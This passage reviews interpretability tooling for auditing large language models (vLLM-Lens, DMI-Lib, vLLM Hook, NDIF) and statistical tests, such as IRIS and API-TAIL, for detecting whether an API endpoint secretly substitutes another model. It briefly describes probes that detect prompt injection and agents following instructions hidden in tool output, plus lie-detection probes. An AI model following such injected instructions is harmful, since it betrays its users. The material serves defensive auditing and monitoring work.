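These libraries are slow at generating thousands of answers because they usually rely on Transformers, which is roughly ten times slower than vLLM at this task. By default, Transformers processes a fixed batch until its longest answer is complete. If 63 answers end after 200 tokens and one continues to 2,000, the GPU spends 90 percent of the steps on a single answer. vLLM starts a new request whenever an answer finishes. It also chooses the batch size automatically, while a Transformers user has to find one that fits in memory.

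Many researchers have therefore generated text in vLLM and replayed it in Transformers to collect activations. This requires two programs and rules out steering.

### Why hooks slow down a fast engine

Attaching PyTorch hooks to a fast engine removes much of its speed advantage. Python hooks don't run while the engine replays recorded GPU operations, so the auditor has to turn the recordings off. Hooks also prevent the engine from merging neighbouring operations. A simple hook copies its data to main memory immediately, pausing the model until the copy finishes.

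Yu and colleagues measured these delays separately while developing DMI-Lib, a library for capturing activations with little slowdown. They ran a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 64 texts at once. The table shows how much longer each step took than in plain Transformers.

| Method | Reading prompts | Generating a token |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | 114% | 117% |
| Built-in Hugging Face option | 106% | 11% |
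| DMI-Lib with Python functions in place of its GPU code | 22% | 64% |
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |

The built-in option barely slows the computation, but the model has to wait for the data to leave the GPU. That wait is long when the model processes prompts, because each step covers thousands of tokens, and short when it generates one token per text. DMI-Lib's Python version copies the data in the background, and about 95 percent or more of its delay comes from slower computation. PyTorch hooks slow the computation and also make the model wait for the data.

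### vLLM-Lens step by step

vLLM-Lens is a free plug-in for vLLM from the UK AI Security Institute, released in 2026. It reads and changes the residual stream, which is enough for probes, steering and activation oracles. The auditor sends vLLM a normal request with an extra setting that asks for the activations of certain layers or supplies a steering vector. The plug-in intercepts the request, removes the extra setting and attaches PyTorch hooks to the model if they aren't already there. It sends any steering vector to the processes that run the model, usually one per GPU.

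The plug-in then has to apply each operation to the right request. Suppose vLLM is processing a 200-token prompt for request A while generating one token each for requests B and C. Every layer produces a table of 202 rows, one per token. vLLM keeps one list of the requests' boundaries in the table (0, 200, 201 and 202) and another of their order. If request A specifies activation capture and B specifies steering, the hook copies rows 0 to 199, adds the steering vector to row 200 and leaves row 201 unchanged. An auditor can therefore steer some answers, run probes on others and question the unmodified model in the same batch.

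When tensor parallelism splits the model, each GPU computes part of a layer's output. The GPUs then add their parts together, and each receives the same complete residual stream. vLLM-Lens copies activations from only one GPU because the other copies would be identical. Every GPU has to add the steering vector, however. If only one did, the GPUs would combine parts of the next layer's output that were computed from different inputs.

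The plug-in moves the captured activations to main memory and compresses them losslessly. When the answer is complete, it collects them from the processes that hold the requested layers and attaches them to vLLM's response. vLLM sometimes computes a few tokens past the end of an answer, and the plug-in leaves out their activations.

### How fast vLLM-Lens is

The developers generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, and saved one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was about 20 percent slower than vLLM running without capture. It was 8.1 times faster than Transformers with hooks, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's version for vLLM and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. For Transformers and TransformerLens, the developers started with a batch size of 512 and halved it until the job fitted in memory. They calculated a suitable batch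 size for nnsight's vLLM version by hand.

These ratios mostly measure how efficiently each program generates long answers, so they don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that TransformerLens and nnsight patch activations equally fast. That finding came from a single batch of prompts, with no text generated. An auditor who only runs existing text through a model should expect much smaller differences.

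The comparison with nnsight may already be out of date. The vLLM-Lens developers tried an unfinished version of nnsight that fixed a performance problem. It matched their plug-in on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. They also ran all the tests on Isambard, the cluster where they had tuned their own software. On the other hand, the test applied the same operation to every request, so it didn't measure the benefit of mixing probes, steering and ordinary questions in one batch.

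A second test ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing conversations. The cluster's servers had four H100s each.

| Model | GPUs | Minutes for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 1:58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 at 8 bits | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 4:26 |

Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, yet its evaluation used 1.2 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5 at Nebius' on-demand H100 rate. Some behaviour that matters to auditors has appeared only in models of about this size. The developers couldn't compare nnsight's vLLM version on several servers because it ran out of memory even with small models.

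vLLM-Lens doesn't capture attention patterns or the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward networks, although an auditor can add hooks for them. Like vLLM itself, it can't compute gradients. It works with Inspect, the institute's software for AI evaluations, so an auditor can add a probe to an existing behavioural test.

### DMI-Lib: capturing more with less delay

DMI-Lib, which Yu and colleagues released in May 2026, copies values as part of the model's own GPU work. The auditor adds a small module called a HookPoint, which takes two lines of code, wherever the model's code produces a value they want to copy. Unlike an ordinary hook, a HookPoint can go between two operations inside a module.

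When the calculation reaches a HookPoint, the GPU copies the value into a reserved buffer in its own memory and continues. This copy is an ordinary GPU operation, so the engine can include it in its recordings. The GPU also writes a short entry with the copy's position and length. A separate program on the main processor checks for new entries, moves the data to main memory in the background and frees the buffer space. DMI-Lib lists in advance which request and tokens each copy will belong to, so it can label the data when it arrives and store it in a database.

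If several GPUs share a model, each GPU has its own buffer and labels the data with that GPU's position in the group. The GPUs exchange no extra data, but the auditor may have to join the pieces of a split activation afterwards.

Yu and colleagues compared DMI-Lib with other tools on one H100, using three models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters. With seven hooks per layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4 to 6.8 percent overhead, PyTorch hooks added 34 to 60 percent, and nnsight added 54 to 71 percent. With only one hook per layer and two more at the end of the model, nnsight's overhead fell to between 21 and 57 percent. When they split the 14-billion-parameter model across up to four GPUs, DMI-Lib was at most 3.3 percent slower than plain Transformers on the same number of GPUs.

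These figures are delays relative to Transformers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 20 percent for vLLM-Lens, which is relative to the much faster vLLM. Yu and colleagues also tested DMI-Lib in vLLM, with requests arriving at random times. Capturing every layer's residual stream slowed generation by less than 10 percent at up to 16 requests a second. This suggests that DMI-Lib is more efficient than vLLM-Lens, but the vLLM-Lens test ran with the engine fully loaded, and nobody has published a test of both under the same conditions.

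A HookPoint in DMI-Lib passes the original value on unchanged, so the library can read activations but can't steer a model or test whether the model uses a piece of information. It also can't read attention scores and patterns under fused attention, so Yu and colleagues switched to unfused attention to study them in a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model.

A HookPoint can slightly change a model's output without editing anything. When the engine merges two operations, the value between them can stay at 32 bits. A HookPoint between the operations forces the GPU to store that value in the model's normal 16-bit format, which would round 1.2345678 to 1.234375. Hooks on queries and keys had this effect at 16 bits but not at 32, and hooks at most other positions left the output identical. These small differences can change which token the model selects, so an auditor should keep the same hooks in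 place throughout a comparison.

DMI-Lib's overhead depends on how much data the auditor collects. In a test with 325 hooks, which overloaded the link to main memory, DMI-Lib caused a slowdown of 575 to 726 percent, compared with 807 percent for PyTorch hooks. Collecting fewer kinds of activation reduced DMI-Lib's overhead to between 0.4 and 16.9 percent.

DMI-Lib can also skip some requests when its buffer fills up. This cut the overhead from 692 to 56 percent in one test. That option suits a company that monitors live traffic and can accept gaps. The default setting, which pauses the model instead, is better for an auditor with a fixed set of texts.

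### vLLM Hook and a distributed logit lens

Ko and colleagues developed vLLM Hook at IBM. When Yu and colleagues tested its initial version at one request a second, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token as with plain vLLM. The later version 1, from November 2026, instead builds its operations into the engine's recordings by default. The researchers describe the remaining delay as small but give no figure.

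The plug-in can capture the residual stream, capture queries and keys, or steer the model. A configuration file lists the layers and attention heads to use. In an example for detecting prompt injection, the file lists 41 heads in an IBM model, and the plug-in saves only the last token's query from each. The software later combines these queries with the saved keys to calculate how much the model attended to its original instructions. In another example, a probe runs before an AI agent acts and estimates the probability that the agent's next step follows an instruction hidden in a tool's output.

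*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes software that applies the logit lens and steering to models split over four 48 GB graphics cards. The software saves activations during generation, then converts them to token predictions in one batch. The paper reports about 20 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 70B while saving activations from every layer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the software was up to 41 times faster than a logit-lens tool that ran the model again for each layer.

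These results need checking before an auditor relies on them. The caption of one speed table still includes a reminder to replace dummy values with measured results. The steering results also list layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers.

### Which tool suits which audit

| Tool | What the auditor can reach | Largest model in the tests above | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers with hooks | Inputs and outputs of any module, gradients, weights | 30 billion parameters | About a tenth of vLLM's speed |
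| TransformerLens | The same, at standard named points, plus attention patterns | 30 billion | 45 times slower than vLLM-Lens at generating text |
| nnsight | Inputs and outputs of any module, gradients | 66 billion, on NDIF | 21–71% overhead on Transformers |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream, reading and steering | 1 trillion | About 20% slower than vLLM |
| DMI-Lib | Most values, reading only | 14 billion | 0.4–6.8% overhead on Transformers, under 10% on vLLM at moderate load |
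| vLLM Hook v1 | Residual stream, queries and keys; steering | Not stated | "Small" delay when generating |
| Desai and colleagues' software | Attention, feed-forward and layer outputs; steering | 70 billion | About 20 tokens a second on four cards |

vLLM-Lens has the strongest evidence supporting its use for probe or steering studies on large models. TransformerLens and nnsight are better suited to tracing how a small model performs a calculation, which takes many short experiments on attention heads and gradients. An auditor can also combine the two kinds of tool, for example by using nnsight to find a promising layer on a few dozen prompts, then vLLM-Lens to test it on thousands.

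### How NDIF runs an experiment

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps models loaded on shared GPUs and runs experiments that researchers write in nnsight. Northeastern University in Boston develops NDIF with funding from the US National Science Foundation. An auditor can test a program on a small model on their own computer, then change the model name in the code and add "remote=True" to run it on NDIF.

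Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a design in which nnsight turns the auditor's code into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the connections between them. A "getter" passes a value from the model to one of the auditor's operations, and a "setter" puts an operation's result back into the model. NDIF receives the graph as a text file, inserts the operations into the model's calculation, runs the combined calculation and returns only the values that the auditor marked for saving.

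The combined calculation can't contain a loop. An auditor can read layer 10 and use the result to change layer 20 in one run, but using layer 20 to change layer 10 takes two runs, because layer 20 depends on layer 10. Errors can be hard to trace because nothing happens until the whole graph is ready, and the vLLM-Lens developers found nnsight difficult to debug for this reason. nnsight can catch some mistakes in advance by checking that the dimensions and number formats of all the values match.

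Several researchers can share one loaded model because each graph changes only its own run. Users can't alter the shared weights directly, so they edit a copy of any parameters they need to change. Anthropic's internal system Garçon instead let researchers attach any code they liked to a model. One person's code could interfere with another's, so each researcher needed a separate copy of the model.

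### NDIF compared with a cluster job and with Petals

On an ordinary cluster, a researcher has to wait for GPUs and load the model before starting an experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared this with NDIF, where the models were already loaded. They tested models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Loading time on the cluster grew almost in proportion to model size, while sending the experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

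That comparison leaves out the wait for GPUs. NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, where other researchers submit ordinary jobs. According to ACCESS, the American programme through which researchers get time on such machines, jobs for Delta's eight-GPU H200 servers waited an average of 4.8 hours, and up to 74 hours, over a 30-day period, and ran for an average of 1.7 hours. An NDIF experiment may take less than a second, so a wait of several hours would be far longer than the experiment itself.

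Petals, an older system, spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. Researchers can change activations only on their own machines, so Petals has to send the activations to the researcher and back in the middle of each run. An auditor who patched DeepSeek-V3 at every layer and position of a 200-token prompt would need 12,200 runs. The residual stream at one layer is 2.9 MB, so the transfers alone would take about 20 minutes at 60 MB a second, the speed of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' test network. NDIF makes the change on the server and can return a single number per run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that the two systems were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

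### Which models fit on NDIF

As of June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s each. NDIF still names both types of GPU. NCSA, which runs Delta, lists 48 GB of memory for each A40 in *Delta Hardware and Network*, so each small server has 192 GB. At 141 GB per H200, the large server has 1,128 GB.

| Model and precision | Weights | Fits on the eight H200s |
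|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16 bits | 810 GB | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1, 8 bits | 671 GB | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1, 16 bits | 1,342 GB | No |
| GLM-5, 8 bits | 745 GB | Yes |
| Amazon Ergo, 8 bits | 1,100 GB | No, almost nothing left for the cache |
| Amazon Ergo, 4.25 bits | 584 GB | Yes |
| Kimi K3, as released | 1,561 GB | No |

The A40 servers can hold Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits, which takes 140 GB, or Qwen3.8-27B with plenty of memory left over. The largest open-weight models of late 2026, including K3.1 Pro and MiniMax's M4, are too big for any of NDIF's servers, so an auditor who wants their activations needs other hardware.

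A model that fits on the hardware may not be available. In June, NDIF listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". The labels presumably mean the first two were loaded and the others could be loaded on request. The two warm models need 1,481 GB together, so the H200 server can't hold both. In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF also shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and an image generator, and offers to load further models on demand, including checkpoints from different stages of training. The on-demand loading grew out of a trial for which NDIF (2025) invited applications in September and October of that year. NDIF's *Get Started* points users to a status page with the full list, which an auditor should check before planning a study.

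### Access, downloads and dependence on one service

NDIF is free, but its computing time is for researchers and educators with an American affiliation or collaborator. nnsight itself is available worldwide. People who don't write code can run some experiments through a website called Workbench.

NDIF's design also limits what an auditor can run. Experiments consist of PyTorch operations and can include a training loop for a probe. They can't permanently change the shared model, so fine-tuning all of its weights would need a private copy. A test in which an AI agent calls tools on the auditor's computer would have to go back and forth between that computer and NDIF's servers on every turn.

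Downloads can be another bottleneck. At 60 MB a second, the 875 GB of activations from a million DeepSeek-V3 tokens would take four hours to download. Running the probe on the server and saving only its scores is usually better. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) also describes plans to limit downloads. Bau, who directs NDIF, hopes that companies will one day let outsiders study private models through such a service, and a cap on downloads would make it impractical to steal the weights piece by piece. Open-weight models don't need this protection, but a general cap would still affect anyone who wants raw activations from them.

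One university team runs NDIF on one research grant. NDIF lists the National Science Foundation as its funder and the Delta supercomputer as the source of its computing capacity. If the funding or Delta became unavailable, users would lose access to the hosted models. They could still run their nnsight code elsewhere, because NDIF designed nnsight to work with both local and remote models. Renting enough hardware for the largest models would be expensive, so it is sensible to keep experiments short and save the exact model and library versions with the results.

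### eDIF and running a private service

NDIF's server software is public, so other institutions can set up their own versions. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European service at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. It had eight A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each, and 16 researchers from seven countries used it in May and June 2025.

A version of Llama 70B took five of the machine's eight GPUs, an 8-billion-parameter model took two and GPT-2 took the last one. The software couldn't put two models on the same GPU, so GPT-2 had a 48 GB card to itself, although its 124 million parameters need only about 0.25 GB at 16 bits. Researchers who wanted a newer model had to wait until the team replaced one of these three.

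The service handled requests in the order they arrived, with more than 700 on its busiest day. Some activation downloads took up to 30 minutes, and models spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed. About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10 to 30 percent of their time, and a third estimated 30 to 50 percent. Few users gave feedback, so these figures may be too favourable.

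Heithoff and colleagues also tried NDIF's software on a university cluster with AMD GPUs. The PyTorch code needed only small changes, but installing the rest was harder. NDIF's software runs in Docker, a system for packaging programs, and the cluster didn't allow Docker for security reasons. The cluster also ended every job after a fixed time, which doesn't suit a service that has to stay available. A group that wants to share a model among several auditors will find it easier to use its own server.

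The team planned to keep eDIF open to selected pilot users after the trial, so new users should ask whether it has space. NDIF is accepting registrations, so it is the easier place to start for an auditor who qualifies and wants to study one of its models.

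## Whether an endpoint serves the model it names

The host chooses the model name on an endpoint. An audit describes the named model only if that model generated the answers, and reading the answers is rarely enough to tell whether it did.

Endpoints with the same label can differ in their weights, precision and serving settings. A host can load a fine-tuned version, an older release or another model altogether. It can also quantize the weights to save memory, which lowers their precision. The serving settings that can differ include the temperature, penalties that make repeated words less likely, the chat template, and any system prompt (standing instructions that the host puts before the customer's text).

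Substitution means serving weights other than those of the named model. Hosts' settings usually differ for honest reasons, since every host has to choose a temperature and template, and few document their choices. Researchers disagree about whether lower precision counts as substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counts a silently quantized copy as a substitute. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calibrates its test on 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies so that it tolerates quantization. An endpoint can therefore pass one test and fail another without the results contradicting each other.

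### Honest variation

Two machines may produce different text even with the same weights. Cai and colleagues put the same 100 questions to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on their own hardware and on several hosts. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token and so involves no random sampling. The hosted and local outputs never matched exactly.

Rounding is one cause. BF16 has eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 and then adding another 1 gives 256, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

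Even a fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical answers, because the order of additions can change with the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a GPU's calculation is often perfectly repeatable for the same batch. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls variation between batches the most common source of numerical noise. In its tests of OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, outputs rarely diverged, and mostly at a small number of token positions.

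At these positions, the model usually gives two or more tokens similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of chip and found almost no variation for probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that calculating at 32 bits removes most of the problem. However, 32-bit weights take twice as much memory as 16-bit ones, so a commercial host is unlikely to use them.

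The choice of inference engine also matters. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) isolates its effect by running the same five models in vLLM, SGLang and three other engines, with Transformers as the reference. A host may also change its set-up without announcing it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes endpoints whose configuration drifts and rotates through many states while the host considers the model unchanged. A test result therefore applies only to the period when the auditor collected the answers, so a long audit may need several tests.

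### Substitution and the checks that miss it

A host can save money by answering with a smaller model than the one it charges for. It may also redirect requests to another model when the advertised one is overloaded, or load the wrong files by mistake. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to proprietary models, and found that about 46 percent of the endpoints it checked failed an identity test. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 gave answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. This failure rate is weak evidence about established hosts of open-weight models, which have different customers and reputations to protect.

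Asking a model for its name is a poor check. Cai and colleagues found that the answers usually included only the model's family and developer, and rarely its size or precision. A host can also use the system prompt to tell the model what to answer.

Benchmarks are better at detecting a much weaker model than a quantized one, which they often miss. In the same study, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a test of general knowledge, and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8 percent. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit copy scored higher. The researchers also trained text classifiers to tell quantized models' answers from the originals', but these were right only 49 to 52 percent of the time, no better than chance.

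A host can cheat on a benchmark by recognising its questions and sending only those to the named model. It can also mix models, for example by sending one request in ten to a cheaper one. Most answers then still come from the named model, which makes statistical tests much less sensitive.

### Comparing samples of text

The tests below all trade off the false-alarm rate against power. The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an endpoint that serves the model it names, and power is the probability of flagging one that doesn't.

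Model equality testing compares a set of answers from the endpoint with a set from an authentic copy. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the software counts the positions where both have the same token or character. It then calculates

distance = similarity within the authentic set + similarity within the endpoint's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and the authentic model answers "yes" 80 percent of the time while the endpoint does so 50 percent of the time. Two answers from the authentic model agree with probability 0.68, two from the endpoint agree with probability 0.5, and an answer from the model agrees with one from the endpoint with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the model and the endpoint had the same probabilities. To allow for chance, the software can shuffle the answers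 between the two sets many times and check whether the real distance is larger than nearly all the distances from the shuffled sets.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared endpoints' answers with those from the authentic weights. With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, their test had a median power of 77 percent to detect quantized and watermarked models, but it was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit copies. In summer 2024, they tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, all serving Llama models, for less than $1 per test. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the authentic model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

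A failed test doesn't show the cause, which could have been quantization, a setting the host ignored or a different model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that would affect the output. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses that one of the researchers is a co-founder of that company. The results are more than two years old, so they are a poor guide to any host's current service.

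Comparing answers character by character can cause false alarms. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this method flagged Hugging Face's copy of Mistral 7B in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21 percent.

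One test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, but 100 from a local copy of the model. At each position in an answer, the local model ranks the whole vocabulary by probability, so the most likely token has rank 1. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The test then calculates the fraction of the 100 local scores that are lower than the endpoint's score. If 30 are lower, the fraction is 0.3. Over many prompts, these fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the endpoint serves the model it names. A cluster near 1 would mean that the endpoint often produces tokens that are unlikely under the local model.

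A host would have trouble recognising the test because it uses everyday prompts and never repeats one. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts and averaged the test's power over all shares of substituted traffic, from none to all. The averages were 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three models and 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit copies. A test that flagged endpoints at random 5 percent of the time would have scored 0.05. The test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that removed a model's restraints, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

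### Comparing log probabilities

Comparing a host's log probabilities with those from a local replay can also reveal a substituted model. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only method because log probabilities are sensitive even to quantization. But the log probabilities also differed when the researchers switched between vLLM and Transformers, or between A100 and H100 GPUs. The auditor therefore has to know how much they vary without any substitution before treating a difference as evidence of one.

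*DiFR* (2025) tests whether differences in a host's output come from rounding or from the host departing from a complete specification of the weights, precision, sampling settings and random seed. A verifier recomputes each answer from that specification and measures how far the host's tokens differ from the recomputed ones. The host must disclose its settings, so the method suits customers who can require this by contract.

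A simpler test compares an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones and needs no local copy of the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and averages its log probability to reduce random noise. The method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier tests. It can't show that the endpoint served the right model to begin with, so an auditor could verify the endpoint once with a more expensive test, then use this one daily until the study ends.

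### IRIS and random strings

When asked for 16 random coin flips, each language model favours certain sequences, and these biases can be used to identify it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of a single output token. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) presents IRIS, which asks for short strings of random digits or bits. The auditor first collects answers from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier on 179 features, such as how often each symbol occurs and how long its runs are. IRIS doesn't need log probabilities or the weights, but it does need a trusted source of authentic answers.

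IRIS can also estimate the share of traffic a host redirects to a substitute model. Suppose the classifier flags 5 percent of authentic answers and 65 percent of the substitute's answers as unusual. If it flags 23 percent of the endpoint's answers, the estimated share is (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05), or 30 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on mixtures of real answers from 17 models. With 80 requests and 30 percent of the traffic redirected, the average power was 0.85 and the false-alarm rate was 0.017. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart with 80 requests. Many of those pairs were closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3, which would also be the most convenient substitutes for a host.

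The researchers then tested whether IRIS could tell 4-bit copies of three Qwen3 models from 16-bit ones. They asked each copy for 16 random bits and removed clues based on the answers' length.

| Model size | Share of 4-bit answers that looked unusual | Requests needed if 10% of traffic is 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 35% | 86 |
| 1.7 billion | 74% | About 40 |
| 4 billion | 100% | 30 |

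The last column is ln(1/δ)/(ε × q), where δ is the chance of missing the substitution (5 percent), ε is the share of redirected traffic and q is the figure in the middle column. Two runs of the 16-bit 0.6-billion-parameter model looked alike, which suggests that the differences were real. Asking for one number from a range of about 100 showed no difference at that size, so detection depends on which question is asked.

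These results are much better than the earlier ones for 4-bit copies, but the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters. Detection became easier as models got larger, and Zhang and colleagues expect that trend to continue. Nobody has shown that it does for the models with hundreds of billions of parameters that auditors most often use through endpoints.

IRIS also compared hosts that sell the same three open-weight models through OpenRouter, and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. The exception was two hosts that both served Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits. But two hosts of Mistral Nemo that both advertised 8 bits were completely distinguishable, so something other than the stated precision must have differed. Since each host offered a model at only one precision, the comparison can't separate the effect of quantization from that of software or settings. A detectable difference between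 hosts is therefore not enough to show that one of them is cheating.

A dishonest gateway could also learn to recognise requests for random bits and answer them with the real model. Rewording the requests helps only partly, since a simple classifier still caught three of four disguised versions. In another experiment, the researchers hid the random bits inside a line of a device log. A filter looking for bare strings of bits in the output missed all these answers, and IRIS could still identify the models.

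### How API-TAIL works

API-TAIL, a test by Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies, checks whether a few of an endpoint's answers come from a different model when most come from the one it names, while allowing for the host's unknown settings. It requires a local copy of the named model and one ordinary text answer per prompt from the endpoint.

The local copy replays each answer and gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The surprisal of the token that the endpoint returned is s = −log(p), where p is that token's probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. From the same probabilities, the software calculates the average surprisal H that the model's own choices would have at that position, and their variance σ². It then adds up the results over the whole answer:

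z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

An answer with a z of 0 is as surprising as the model's own answers usually are. Suppose a 30-token answer has an average surprisal of 1.6, the model's own average would be 0.9, and the variance is 1.2 at each position. Then z = 30 × 0.7 / √36 = 3.5. The model's own answers would rarely score that high.

Subtracting H keeps the score from penalizing answers on open-ended topics. A poem contains many improbable words, but H is high too, because the model spreads its probability over many possible words. A substitute stands out when its words are less probable under the named model than expected in their context.

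The host's temperature affects every score. If it is higher than the auditor assumed, even authentic answers look too surprising. API-TAIL therefore recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and picks the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero. This removes a shift common to all the answers but leaves individual outliers in place. In one test with a true temperature of 0.5, the estimate was 0.498 when all the answers were authentic and 0.567 when 10 percent came from a substitute model. Without this step, power fell to zero in three of the four test conditions.

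The software then counts the answers whose z is above 3. Even an honest endpoint may produce several, especially if it uses repetition penalties or its own system prompt. To set a threshold for this count, the auditor generates answers with the local copy under 16 to 19 plausible configurations that vary in temperature, penalties, prompt and precision. For each configuration, the software simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count that 95 percent of them don't exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts.

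For audits of 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8 outliers. If a host redirects 10 percent of its traffic, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute. With a threshold of 7, an alarm requires at least 8 outliers, so about 40 percent of the substitute's answers have to be outliers, or fewer if some authentic answers are too.

The list of configurations used for calibration has to reflect the settings that real endpoints use. Alibaba's own endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B, for example, appears to apply a penalty of about 1.5 to words that have already occurred. In audits with short answers, API-TAIL wrongly flagged that endpoint 27 percent of the time when the calibration left out penalties and 3.5 percent of the time when it included them.

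### What API-TAIL caught and missed

Mei and colleagues tested real endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B on OpenRouter. They classed 26 as plain, meaning the host advertised 8 or 16 bits or gave no precision, documented no system prompt of its own, and applied the temperature setting. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on each of them. The researchers had no independent proof that these hosts were honest, but a low rate of alarms across so many companies is reassuring.

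They measured power by mixing real answers from substitute models with authentic ones they generated locally. The table shows how often API-TAIL raised an alarm with 200 requests and 10 percent substitution. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and a fixed temperature. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and used the host's default settings.

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
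|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

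API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three settings all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the two lower non-zero detection rates to 62 and 71 percent, but made no difference for long answers from Alibaba's platform. Even when these made up a quarter of the traffic, API-TAIL detected them at most 7 percent of the time. Long answers from an outside host of the same model were much easier to detect, so the result depends on both the substitute model and how the host serves it.

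The researchers ran the two older text tests on the short answers with the same broad set of honest configurations. Both had zero power at 10 percent substitution. The result shows how much sensitivity a test can lose when it has to tolerate every plausible setting, but the researchers developed the competing test and had to adapt the older ones.

API-TAIL provides little evidence about the precision of an endpoint's weights. Ten further endpoints fell outside the plain group because they served 4-bit weights, documented adding their own system prompt, ignored the temperature setting, or did more than one of these. The 4-bit endpoints almost always passed with short answers, partly because the calibration included 4-bit weights. With long answers, the 4-bit Qwen endpoints still passed, but the 4-bit Gemma endpoints failed between 2 and 53 percent of the time. One Qwen endpoint that advertised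 8-bit weights and added its own system prompt failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. Its weights may well have been authentic, but its answers would still be a poor basis for auditing the bare model.

### The cost of a local copy

Auditing a model of about 30 billion parameters with API-TAIL costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes of scoring on one GPU, plus the time to generate the calibration answers. Kimi K3 is too large for one GPU, so an auditor would need two H200 servers or the slow method of loading one layer at a time, and would also have to generate thousands of calibration answers. An auditor who can do that may not need the endpoint.

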